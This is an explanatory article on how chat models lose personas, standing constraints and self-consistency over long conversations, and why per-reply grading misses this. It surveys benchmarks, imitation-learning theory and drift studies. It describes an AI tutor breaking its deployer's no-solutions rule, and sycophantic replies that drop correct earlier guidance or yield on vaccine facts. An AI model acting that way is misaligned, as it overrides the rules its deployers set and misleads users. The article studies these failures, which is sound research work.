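# Why good single replies do not guarantee a stable persona and kept constraints in long conversations

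## How a chat model holds a conversation, and what consistency means

A chat model is a large language model trained to reply to messages, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its consistency is how well it keeps its assigned character, follows the instructions it started with and avoids contradicting its earlier replies over a conversation. A model can fail at all three even when each reply looks good on its own.

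Suppose a school sets up a chat model as an algebra tutor and tells it never to give the answer, only to ask questions that lead the student to it. A student asks for the solution of 3x + 7 = 22, and the model asks what the student could subtract from both sides. By turn 12 the student is tired, and the model works through a nearly identical equation from start to finish. A few turns later it is filling in last steps to save time. At turn 30 the student pastes in 4x − 9 = 15, and the model replies that x = 6, with a neat explanation. The reply breaks the school's rule, but it is correct, clear and friendly, and a grader who saw only that reply and the message before it would rate it highly.

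The lesson is invented, but its set-up is common. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a tutoring mode in ChatGPT that, at launch, relied only on written instructions to give hints and guiding questions instead of answers. OpenAI chose this approach because it could revise instructions quickly. It accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a drawback and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a paper on training AI tutors, also describes the slide towards solutions, noting that models optimised for helpfulness tend to help too much and reveal solutions too early.

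### What the model reads before each reply

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it (some papers call this a round), and a session is a whole conversation. Nothing inside the model changes between turns. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full conversation every time. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it. Even then, the earlier text counts as input, and OpenAI bills for it again at every turn.

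Before each reply, software called a chat template joins the instructions and messages into one string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The string starts with the system prompt, the instructions that whoever deploys the model writes before the conversation, usually to set the persona and the rules. The earlier user messages and model replies follow in order, each between markers that label the speaker. A marker after the newest user message opens the model's turn, and the model continues the string from there, one token at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training chat models, illustrates this with a system prompt for a chatbot that talks like a pirate. The user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model answers six, and the user asks whether it is sure. The model's earlier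 answer, "six", is now part of the text it reads when it writes its next reply.

So a model's earlier replies become part of its input. Anthropic notes that developers may also write the earlier assistant messages themselves, and the model will continue from them. In the algebra lesson, the input at turn 30 contains the rule once, at the top, followed by 29 replies, the latest of which show a tutor doing the student's work. A lapse in the history can make another more likely.

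The string cannot grow past the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one request, counting the input, the reply and any hidden reasoning before the reply. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes how messages and replies accumulate in the window turn by turn, and mentions that chat applications may manage it on a "first in, first out" basis, which drops the oldest material. Other systems replace old turns with a summary or look up relevant pieces when they need them. A rule from the user's first message can be lost this way, and the model then cannot recover it. But thirty turns of algebra fill only a small part of a current context window, so the tutor's rule is still in the text when the model breaks it in reply 30.

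### Three kinds of consistency

The most familiar requirement is fidelity to a persona, the character, role or manner that a model is meant to keep. Replies can match a persona more or less closely in knowledge, style and what the model says about itself, and persona drift is a move away from the persona during a session. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a simulated patient with depression who turns cheerful after a single exchange and a simulated high-school student who suddenly reasons like a postgraduate. A model with no assigned persona still has a default one, the helpful assistant that its training produced, and the patient's cheerfulness looks much like a return to that default.

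A standing constraint is a requirement that every later reply must meet, such as a format, a prohibition, or a fact already fixed. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) call keeping such constraints "instruction retention" in *MultiChallenge*, a test of multi-turn conversation. In one of their cases, a user planning a children's film festival asks the model in the first message never to recommend a film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Some turns later, the user asks for historical films that show diverse cultures and time periods, without mentioning ratings again. The reply passes if the films still suit the audience. A later version for spoken dialogue, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), adds rules that accumulate and rules that apply only under certain conditions.

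A model should avoid contradicting itself even when no one has instructed it to. *MultiChallenge* includes a case in which the model explains how to set up an e-reader and lists registration as the step after connecting to Wi-Fi. The user later says that the Wi-Fi is connected and the only thing left is to choose a book. If the model agrees, it contradicts its own earlier guidance by skipping registration. Agreeing in this way to please the user, despite having better information, is called sycophancy.

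Any of these can fail while the others hold. The algebra tutor stays patient and encouraging and never contradicts itself, but it breaks its constraint. A pirate chatbot can obey every rule but gradually slip into formal business English. A simulated patient can stay in character but say it has no siblings in one reply and describe a sister's wedding in another.

Abdulhai and colleagues measure part of this with a grader that compares two pieces of text and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they are not. For prompt-to-line consistency, the grader compares each reply with the original prompt, and the score is the average over all replies. For line-to-line consistency, it compares each reply, from the second on, with every earlier reply by the same speaker. A single conflict gives that reply a 0, and the score is again the average. If the patient who later mentions a sister gives ten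 replies, and the prompt does not mention siblings, prompt-to-line consistency is 10 out of 10. Line-to-line consistency is 8 out of 9, because the reply about the wedding conflicts with an earlier one. For another measure, they put a fixed list of questions to the conversation after each turn, such as whether the patient enjoys large gatherings, and check the answers against the persona. This is meant to detect beliefs that shift even though no single sentence contradicts anything.

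These measures do not exactly match the three requirements. The prompt in prompt-to-line consistency includes the persona, the strategy and the task, so a leaked solution and a lost pirate accent would lower the same score. *Audio MultiChallenge* counts established personas under self-coherence, together with facts and opinions. Two papers that report "consistency" may therefore be measuring different things. Averages also suit some requirements better than others. A tutor that gives away one solution in thirty replies still scores 0.97, even if that solution was to an exam question.

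Persona and constraints also overlap as concepts. One could say that refusing to give answers is part of being a tutor, in which case the algebra tutor has also drifted from its persona. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), a conceptual paper on whether an AI system remains the same conversational partner over time, instead distinguishes who is speaking, what the speaker is trying to achieve, and what the speaker asserts as true or valuable. For testing, the practical difference is how much text a grader needs to read. A grader who knows the rule can spot a forbidden solution in one reply, but usually needs several replies to notice that a voice has gone flat.

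### Changes that are not failures

People change their minds, so a useful model can't hold them to their first request. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues include conversations in which a user revises a schedule several times and then asks to return to an earlier version. The model should follow that latest instruction and find the correct version. In their tests of instruction retention, by contrast, nothing the user says later conflicts with the opening rule, so the user has not given the model permission to break it.

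The rules can change during a conversation. Anthropic lets developers insert a new system message partway through, with the same authority as the original system prompt, and students can switch OpenAI's study mode on and off during a conversation. A tutor that gives the answer after the student has switched the mode off has not broken a rule. But a change counts only if it comes from someone entitled to make it. In the algebra lesson, the school set the rule, so it still applies however often the student asks for the solution.

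Characters also change over time. In *PHASE-Tree*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the example of Chandler Bing from the television series *Friends*, who begins as a sarcastic man afraid of commitment and ends as a trusting husband. A model that still plays commitment for laughs in a marriage scene gets his voice right but ignores how he has changed, which they call stale-state failure. Their remedy sorts a character's attributes by how easily they may change. Name, gender and backstory stay fixed, mood is updated every scene, and a relationship can change after a single decisive event. Personality and speaking style may change only on evidence from at least 16 episodes, including at least six highly significant events. They chose these thresholds by hand to suit the pace of television and novels. Still, anyone who measures persona drift has to decide which changes to allow and on what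 evidence, because otherwise every change counts as a fault or none does.

Changes of opinion are the hardest to classify. Natangelo's criterion is that a change should have a reason in the conversation and that the speaker should acknowledge it openly. In his example, a model says at turn 5 that the evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. At turn 8 the user asserts the opposite, and the model answers that the user may be right. No new evidence has come up, so this is drift. If the model had made an arithmetic error at turn 5 and admitted it at turn 8, it would also have contradicted itself, but with good reason. A measure based only on contradictions between replies cannot distinguish these cases, and a model could score well on it by repeating its mistakes.

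### How developers train and grade replies

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example replies word by word. For a tutor, the examples might be transcripts of good lessons, written by teachers or a stronger model. Each small update makes the next word of the example more probable, given the words before it.

In preference training, a person or another model compares two whole replies to the same message and marks the better one. Training then moves the model towards replies like the preferred one and away from replies like the other. Lambert stresses that this also teaches the model what to avoid, which example replies alone do not. If the person marking the pair sees only the student's last message, the reply with the full solution will often look more helpful.

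In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate model that has learned from many marked pairs to predict which reply people would prefer. Some methods of preference training skip the reward model and learn from the pairs directly. In the standard version of reinforcement learning, the model answers messages from a fixed collection. It writes one reply, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated conversation, so its reply doesn't affect what it reads next.

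On-policy text is text written by the model being trained, as opposed to text from people or other models. In a conversation, a reply and the history before it can have different authors, so the distinction is easy to blur. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) contrasts single-turn reinforcement learning, where the model answers a history taken from a dataset, with multi-turn reinforcement learning, where it has to continue its own conversations, including any bad habits already in them. In the multi-turn case, a simulated user, normally another language model, writes the user's messages. Scoring methods vary. That paper scores every reply and averages the scores over the conversation. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), in which a model tutors a simulated student through a maths problem, rewards the full conversation,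 not individual turns.

LLM judges, language models that grade the output of other models, now do much of the scoring in training and testing, in large part because they cost less than human judges. By Lambert's figures for 2026, one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, and one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. In long conversations, the quality of the scoring depends heavily on what the judge is given to read. If it is given only reply 30, it has no record of the algebra tutor's rule. If it is given all thirty turns, it has to find the rule and connect it to the last reply, which the tutor failed to do. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues avoid this problem by having people write, for each test conversation, a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone. In one conversation, the user mentions early on that his girlfriend has a nut allergy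 and later asks for dessert recipes, and the judge's question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts.

### Why the single reply became the unit

Early tests of language models used isolated prompts such as exam questions, maths problems and one-off instructions. Even MT-Bench, one of the first tests of multi-turn conversation and an early example of using LLMs as judges, consisted of 80 dialogues of two turns each, according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

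Training data has also focused on single replies, largely because of cost. Comparing two conversations takes a person longer than comparing two replies, because they must read both conversations in full and weigh differences that may be small and scattered over many turns. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for conversations, observes that widely used preference datasets therefore consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of conversations that are identical up to the last reply. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same emphasis in open recipes for training chat models, and adds that simulated users are hard to build well and real conversations are expensive to collect by hand. This finding covers only published recipes, and the leading companies do not release the full details of theirs.

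Live conversations are also hard to compare, whatever the testing budget. Once two models have given different first replies, the user's next messages will differ too, and by turn 10 the two sessions may be about different things. Nobody can then compare them line by line, or say with confidence which early reply caused a late failure. Many multi-turn tests solve this by fixing the transcript in advance, so that every model reads the same history and writes only the next reply. But in such a test of the algebra tutor, the test's designers would write the 29 earlier replies. If those replies all kept the rule, the model would never face a history in which it had already begun to break it.

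## What a score for single replies implies about a whole session

Suppose the algebra tutor gives away a solution in 2% of its replies, and lessons last 50 turns, so there is one lapse per lesson on average. A grader who sampled single replies would give the tutor the same score however the lapses were spread across lessons, but the number of clean lessons, those with no lapses, depends on that spread. If every lesson contains exactly one lapse, none are clean. If each reply carries an independent 2% risk, about 36% of lessons are clean (0.98^50). If the tutor lapses at every turn in 2% of lessons and never in the others, 98% are clean.

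The 36% figure depends on three assumptions from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which are that accuracy p is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that no error can be repaired. The chance of completing t steps without an error is then p^t, which falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For the tutor, this means more than half of lessons contain a lapse by turn 35. Keeping nine in ten lessons free of lapses for 50 turns would require a lapse rate of about 0.2% per turn, a tenth of the present rate.

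Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only as an illustration, and their own measurements don't fit them. In their task, models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect at the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failed runs.

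Experiments that edit the history suggest that one lapse can affect the rest of the lesson. Suppose the tutor's risk of lapsing is 2% per turn until the first lapse and 30% at every turn after it. A first-turn test would still measure 2%, but the lapse rate at turn 50 would be about 20%, because only 37% of lessons are still clean before that turn and the other 63% carry the 30% risk. The average 50-turn lesson would contain 6.1 lapses instead of one. The share of lessons that stay clean through all 50 turns would still be 36%, because the extra risk starts only after the first lapse.

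So the two obvious ways to summarise whole sessions can mislead in opposite directions. Counting only clean lessons misses the five extra lapses. Pooling all the turns gives a lapse rate of 12%, and anyone who then assumes lapses are independent will expect only one or two clean lessons in a thousand. A test that used a fixed transcript in which the rule was always kept would show a lapse rate of 2% even at turn 50.

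The table compares these cases and adds one in which half of the lessons have a 4% risk of a lapse at each turn and the other half have none. This could happen if half of the students never push for the answer. Every row has a lapse rate of 2% at the first turn. In the first row, the single lapse is equally likely to fall at any turn.

| Pattern of lapses | Lapses per lesson | Clean lessons | Lapse rate at turn 50, all lessons | Lapse rate at turn 50, lessons clean until then |
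|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in every lesson | 1 | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Independent | 1 | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| Half of lessons at 4%, half at zero | 1 | 56% | 2% | 0.5% |
| All in the same 2% of lessons | 1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 30% risk after the first lapse | 6.1 | 36% | 20% | 2% |

The last column is the hazard, the risk of a first failure at a given turn among sessions that have not yet failed. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), a study of how long models hold on to correct answers under pressure, gives the share of sessions still clean after turn t as (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)), where h(t) is the hazard at turn t. This formula holds even when turns are not independent and the risk changes from turn to turn, and 0.98^50 is the special case in which the hazard is 0.02 at all fifty turns. A tester can therefore calculate the share of clean sessions from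 the hazards at every turn, but the first-turn rate supplies only one of the fifty factors.

### Errors that compound

Research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert, gives a reason to expect long sessions to go worse than single replies suggest. The expert might be a person steering a car in a racing game. The learner trains to choose the same action as the expert in each situation the expert met. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations is also imitation learning, where the expert is whoever wrote the example replies, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next reply.

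Ordinary statistical learning assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that an imitator violates this assumption because its actions affect what it encounters next. They showed that its total loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate this result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the imitator's error rate is e, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Then the imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most eT².

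Following the learner up to its first error shows where the square comes from. Until then, it is in situations the expert would also have met, so the probability that it makes any error over the T steps is at most eT. After the error, it may be in situations the expert never met. The theorem assumes nothing about how it behaves there, so each of the remaining steps, at most T of them, may add the maximum loss of 1. Multiplying eT by T gives the bound.

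For the tutor, with e = 0.02 and T = 50, the bound is 50 extra lapses. A lesson has only 50 replies, so the bound rules nothing out. A learner can reach it with an average error rate of 2% in the expert's situations if it always errs at the first step and never at the others. If that first error makes every later reply wrong, all 50 replies are wrong. If the 2% is spread evenly over the steps and every lapse is permanent, the expected number of wrong replies is 18.8.

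Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence and reads its own last prediction as input. In the example's formula, the learner switches between being right and being wrong with probability e at each step, so an error lasts until a second one cancels it. With e = 0.02 and T = 50 steps, the formula gives 14.6 expected mistakes, compared with one if errors did not affect later predictions.

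Costs grow more slowly when the learner trains on situations it reaches itself. The second theorem measures e in those situations and adds a quantity u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is at most ueT. If the only cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. But if one wrong action can spoil the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

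With u = 1, e = 0.02 and T = 50, the limit is one lapse per lesson. Here the 2% is the error rate in the tutor's own situations, while the earlier 2% was measured in the expert's. The tutor whose risk jumps to 30% has an error rate of 2% in the expert's situations but 12% in its own, which gives the same six lapses as before (50 × 0.12). The linear bound is reassuring only if training lowers that 12%.

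Ross and colleagues propose a method for doing so called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner performs the task, the expert marks what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. For the tutor, a teacher might take a transcript in which the model had already given away two solutions and write the reply that returns to asking questions. The method beat earlier ones at driving in *Super Tux Kart* and playing *Super Mario Bros.*

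Its guarantee requires an expert who can answer throughout training and some version of the learner that can do well on all the collected situations at once. The proof also requires the training loss to be strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which the losses of large neural networks generally are not. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T.

### When length stops mattering

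Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that under certain conditions, the error of plain imitation does not depend on the length of the task, even without correction by the expert. Researchers had long treated the square law as a reason to distrust plain imitation for long tasks.

There are four main conditions. First, the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalises it more the less probability it assigned to the expert's action. Second, the family of models being trained contains one that behaves exactly like the expert. Third, the same parameters serve every step, as they do in a transformer, so a longer task does not mean more to learn. Fourth, the total reward for the whole task has a fixed ceiling R. A single mark for keeping the rule throughout the lesson meets this last condition, but a point for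 every good turn does not, because the possible total grows with the number of turns.

For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's shortfall is then at most 8R × ln(2N/δ)/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations, N is the number of models in the family, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The number of turns, T, does not appear in this formula. Suppose the logarithm is 10 and the tutor learns from 8,000 complete lessons. With one mark per lesson, the expected loss is at most 0.01 marks, whether lessons last 50 turns or 500. With one point per turn, the limit grows linearly with length, from 0.5 points for 50 turns to 5 points for 500. The logarithm would be far larger for real language models, so only the pattern applies to them.

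The proof replaces the error per step with the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once during the task. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. The logarithmic losses over a demonstration add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the whole demonstration, so training on this loss targets behavior over the whole task.

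This does not contradict the older theorem, which starts from a given error rate per step. In the table, a 2% rate per reply could mean that lapses are spread over every lesson or confined to a few. Foster and colleagues bound the share of lessons that contain any departure, and the rate per reply does not determine that share. Their result therefore does not justify inferring the quality of a session from a score for single replies.

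The theorem's guarantee also depends on full-length demonstrations. The mostly single-turn training recipes that Graf and colleagues describe include few examples of a fiftieth turn, so the theorem does not guarantee how a model trained on them will behave at turn 50.

Even with full-length demonstrations, the length of a lesson can matter again when the expert's choices are partly random, as a human teacher's are. The result still holds if each lesson gets a single mark. But if each turn is worth a point, keeping the total loss steady over lessons ten times as long may take a hundred times as many demonstrations.

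Foster and colleagues trained imitators of a simulated walker and an Atari game player on tasks of 50 to 500 steps, and the imitators' shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with length. It did grow when they trained a small language model to close strings of nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert itself having to become more complex as the strings got longer. A lesson in which the student keeps adding requests that the tutor must remember may be more like the bracket task than the walking task.

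The condition hardest to verify for language models is that the model family contains an exact match for the expert. In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when this condition fails, for instance when a small model learns from a stronger one or cannot see information the expert used. They construct cases in which some model in the family comes close to the expert over the whole sequence, but ordinary training picks one whose error is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which reaches thousands in a 50-turn lesson. They prove that no training objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid this in general. Other methods can in principle, but under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can avoid it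 entirely in the simplified class of models they analyse.

### Drift that settles at a level

These results compare a learner with its expert at the end of a task, and show little about how behaviour changes from one turn to the next. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift in conversations rises or falls to a steady level and then fluctuates around it, and that reminders can lower that level.

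They measure drift as the distance between the model's probabilities for its next tokens and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible token, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and then averages over tokens, weighting each by the tested model's probability. It is zero when the models agree exactly and has no upper limit. If D(t) is the divergence at turn t, their model of its course is

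D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

The function g is the systematic push from imperfect memory, η is random noise of limited size, and δ is the effect of a reminder, zero when there is none. The steady level D* is the divergence at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, they fit a straight line, a + bD, to the change from each turn to the next, where D is the current divergence. A negative b means high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The line crosses zero at D* = −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders, a is 29.2 and b is −1.43, so the estimate of D* is 20.4. With reminders, it is 17.6.

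They ran two experiments. In the first, a model rewrites a passage eight times as exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit. From the second turn on, the user makes requests that conflict with the rules, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote, and reminders come at turns 3 and 6. The second experiment uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent with booking and ordering tools serves a simulated customer. The tested models play the customer, each with a profile and a goal, over about ten turns, with reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. One customer gives a date of birth it was not supposed to disclose.

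In τ-bench, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band. Reminders lowered average divergence by 7% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 6% for Qwen2-7B and 12% for LLaMA-3.1-70B. An LLM judge that knew the customer's goal scored the replies from 1 to 5, and reminders raised the average scores from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. These scores are the paper's best evidence that reminders help. They also show that steady replies are not necessarily good, since a customer can stay at 2.8 out of 5.

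The evidence for a restoring force is much weaker. An eight-turn run contains only seven changes from one turn to the next, and the rank correlations printed beside the fits are all values that seven data points can produce. The method would also show a restoring force where there was none. If each turn's divergence were an independent draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the slope b would be about −1. Four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25.

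A slow, unlimited rise in divergence would look similar. If divergence rose by half a unit per turn, with random variation of about four units, the slope over eight turns would still be near −0.94. Over 50 turns, that rise would add about 25 units, more than the level estimated for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

Another problem is that the fit behind the figure of 17.6 has a slope of −2.44, so each deviation from D* is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction. A model one unit above D* would be expected to be 1.4 units below it at the next turn and 2.1 above it at the one after, with the swings continuing to grow. If the fit is right, the model would not settle at 17.6. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is therefore poor evidence for a lower equilibrium, although reminders may well have helped.

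Another difficulty is that the divergence measures distance from GPT-4.1 rather than from the original goal. GPT-4.1 has that goal in its input, but it also has the same history as the tested model. If three leaked solutions in a lesson led both models to leak a fourth, the divergence would be near zero. The divergence can also be large when both models refuse to give the answer but word the refusal differently. A flat curve shows that the tested model is not moving further from GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 may be drifting too.

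The paper also derives a limit on how far divergence can stray from its level:

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ).

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of a deviation that survives to the next turn, ε is the largest possible noise, and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term fades with time. When the reminders are stronger than the noise, the second term is negative, so the upper bound on the distance eventually falls below zero, which is impossible for a distance. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the bound approaches −2.

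The repair is simple if reminders act at every turn with constant strength. They lower the level by δ̄/(1 − λ), which is 4 units in this example, and the divergence stays within ε/(1 − λ), or 2 units, of the new level despite noise. But taking λ to be below 1 already means assuming that deviations shrink, so the formula cannot explain why drift would settle.

A lapse rate can also settle even when lapses compound. For the tutor whose risk jumps to 30%, the rate rises from 2% and levels off at 30%, because eventually nearly every lesson has had a lapse. By the eighth turn the rate is only 5.7%, so a run as short as the rewriting task would not show that it levels off or how high it gets.

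### What data could decide between them

Existing data count against assuming, as a general rule, that every step carries the same independent risk of failure. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight models a version of the marshmallow test, in which waiting earns a larger reward. At each of 20 steps, a model either waits or takes a smaller reward, which ends the run. The models took the smaller reward at the first step in about 6.2% of 84,540 runs. If that risk had applied independently at every step, 28% of runs would have reached the end, but 82% did, so extrapolating from the first step would have greatly overstated how often the models failed to wait.

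Part of the reason is that the runs were not alike. Telling a model to act as a child, rather than an adult, multiplied its odds of giving in at any step by almost nine, and high-risk runs drop out early. The risk also changed differently by model, staying nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaking early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaking twice for Llama-3.1-8B. The instructions allowed models to take the reward, so the test measures persistence more than obedience.

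Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* also reports falling hazards. Ord withdrew an earlier suggestion that AI agents fail at a constant rate over long tasks after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found a falling rate for every model. The typical estimate implies that the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. These figures come from comparing tasks of different lengths, not turns within one conversation.

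Li and colleagues challenged nine models' correct answers for up to eight turns. Abrupt changes from one user message to the next raised the hazard, but a larger total of such changes went with a lower hazard, which they interpreted as a sign of adaptation. Selection could also explain this, because conversations that survive large changes are more likely to be robust. In the table, the hazard falls from 2% to 0.5% when half of the lessons carry no risk, even though no tutor in that row adapts.

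These hazards can't show whether errors compound, because they count only first failures. Testers would have to let sessions continue and record every later lapse. Even then, finding more lapses after a first one would not prove that errors compound. In the mixed row of the table, lessons with an earlier lapse have a 4% risk at turn 50 and those without one have a 0.5% risk, although no lapse has caused another. If Ross and Bagnell's argument is right, inserting a lapse into an otherwise identical history should raise the risk of later lapses, and training on the model's own lapses, with corrections, should shrink that increase.

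One could test the result of Foster and colleagues by training the same model on equal numbers of complete lessons lasting 10, 50 or 200 turns, with the same rule and no increase in difficulty. If the result holds, the share of lessons in which the model departs from the expert at least once should not rise with length. If it rose for a small model copying a strong one but not for a model copying its equal, that would point to the mismatch that Rohatgi and colleagues studied.

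For Dongre and colleagues, the most direct check is to start some sessions with a clean history and others with one full of lapses. If drift has a single steady level, both groups should converge on it, and the effect of one reminder should fade at the same rate as the gap between the groups. If each turn is independent of earlier ones, the gap should vanish at once. For the tutor whose risk jumps to 30%, the gap would close very slowly, from 28 percentage points at the first turn to 23 at turn 10 and 4 at turn 100. Runs of eight or ten turns would be too short to distinguish this from a gap that never closes, but the 100-turn dialogues used in some persona tests would be long enough.

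## The same task given in one message and spread over several

Comparing a single reply with a whole conversation is fair only if the task stays the same. Otherwise, a lower score at turn 10 may mean that the tenth question was harder. To keep the task fixed, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took test problems that models normally receive in one message and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed turn by turn. All 15 models they tested did worse overall when the problem arrived in pieces. ICLR (2026), a leading machine learning conference, named the work one of its outstanding papers, and several later studies reuse its method.

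### How one problem becomes a conversation

In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to collect 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The split version has five pieces, called shards. The first always gives the goal, here "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other four add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers after the fourth shard will probably say three hours, which fits the first four shards but is wrong for the full problem.

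The researchers used GPT-4o to propose the shards, then reviewed and edited them by hand. Together, the shards had to contain the same information as the original, and all but the first had to make sense in any order. To check this, they combined the shards into a single message, once in order and once shuffled, and dropped any problem on which the score fell below 80% of the score on the original.

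GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given all the shards, chooses the one that best fits the tested model's last reply, and rephrases it, revealing at most one per turn. The tested model is not told that more information is coming. A second component sorts each reply into types such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer, and the system grades the attempts. The conversation ends at the first correct answer or when the shards run out. The tested model can therefore make several attempts, which should work in its favour, since the single-message version allows only one. The researchers read 200 of these conversations and judged that simulation errors had spoiled about 2% of them.

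The study has five conditions:

| Condition | What the user sends | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original problem in one message | Whether the model can do the task |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a bulleted list in one message | Whether the rewording lost information or confused the model |
| SHARDED | One shard per turn | The effect of spreading the task out |
| RECAP | One shard per turn, then a last message repeating them all | Whether a full restatement at the end repairs the damage |
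| SNOWBALL | At each turn, a new shard and all the earlier ones | Whether constant reminders prevent the damage |

A model that does well with FULL and CONCAT but badly with SHARDED can do the task and handle the new wording, so its poor results must come from having the task spread over several messages.

### How large the drop is

The main experiment used 600 problems from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic word problems, captioning tables and summarising about 20 documents. Each model attempted each problem ten times under each of FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and included two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced nearly all of the models tested.

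On average, the models kept 95% of their FULL score under CONCAT but only 61% under SHARDED. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 35.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.5%. Reasoning before each reply didn't help.

The paper describes the drop as 25 points (from about 90% to 65%), as 35%, and as 39%. Only the 39% follows directly from the published scores. It is the average percentage drop from each FULL score to the matching SHARDED score, so every task counts equally, however low its scores. For example, GPT-4o-mini's score for summaries falls from 14.9 to 7.2, which is a loss of under 8 points but counts as 52%.

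A fall from 90 to 65 is a relative loss of 28%, not 35%, so the three figures can't all describe the same average. In the published scores, the average over all six tasks falls by about 26 points, but from roughly 66 to 39 rather than from 90 to 65. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the average falls by about 35 points, from 84 to 49. The 35% may come from this drop, although the paper does not explain it.

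Once a task is split, the number of turns hardly affects the drop. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split 31 problems into two to eight shards. Both models were already much less reliable with two shards, and splitting the problems further made little difference. If errors had built up from turn to turn, as in the theory of imitation learning, the loss would have grown with the number of turns.

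### Aptitude and unreliability

Because models write with some randomness, ten runs of the same problem can end differently. Laban and colleagues use this variation to separate what a model can do at its best from how dependably it does it. If S₁ to S_N are the scores from N runs of one problem, on a scale from 0 to 100, then

average performance = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

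unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

They calculate all three for each problem and then average over problems. Suppose a model attempts ten problems ten times each and succeeds in 60 of the 100 runs. If it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves nine of the problems in six or seven of ten runs each and never solves the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

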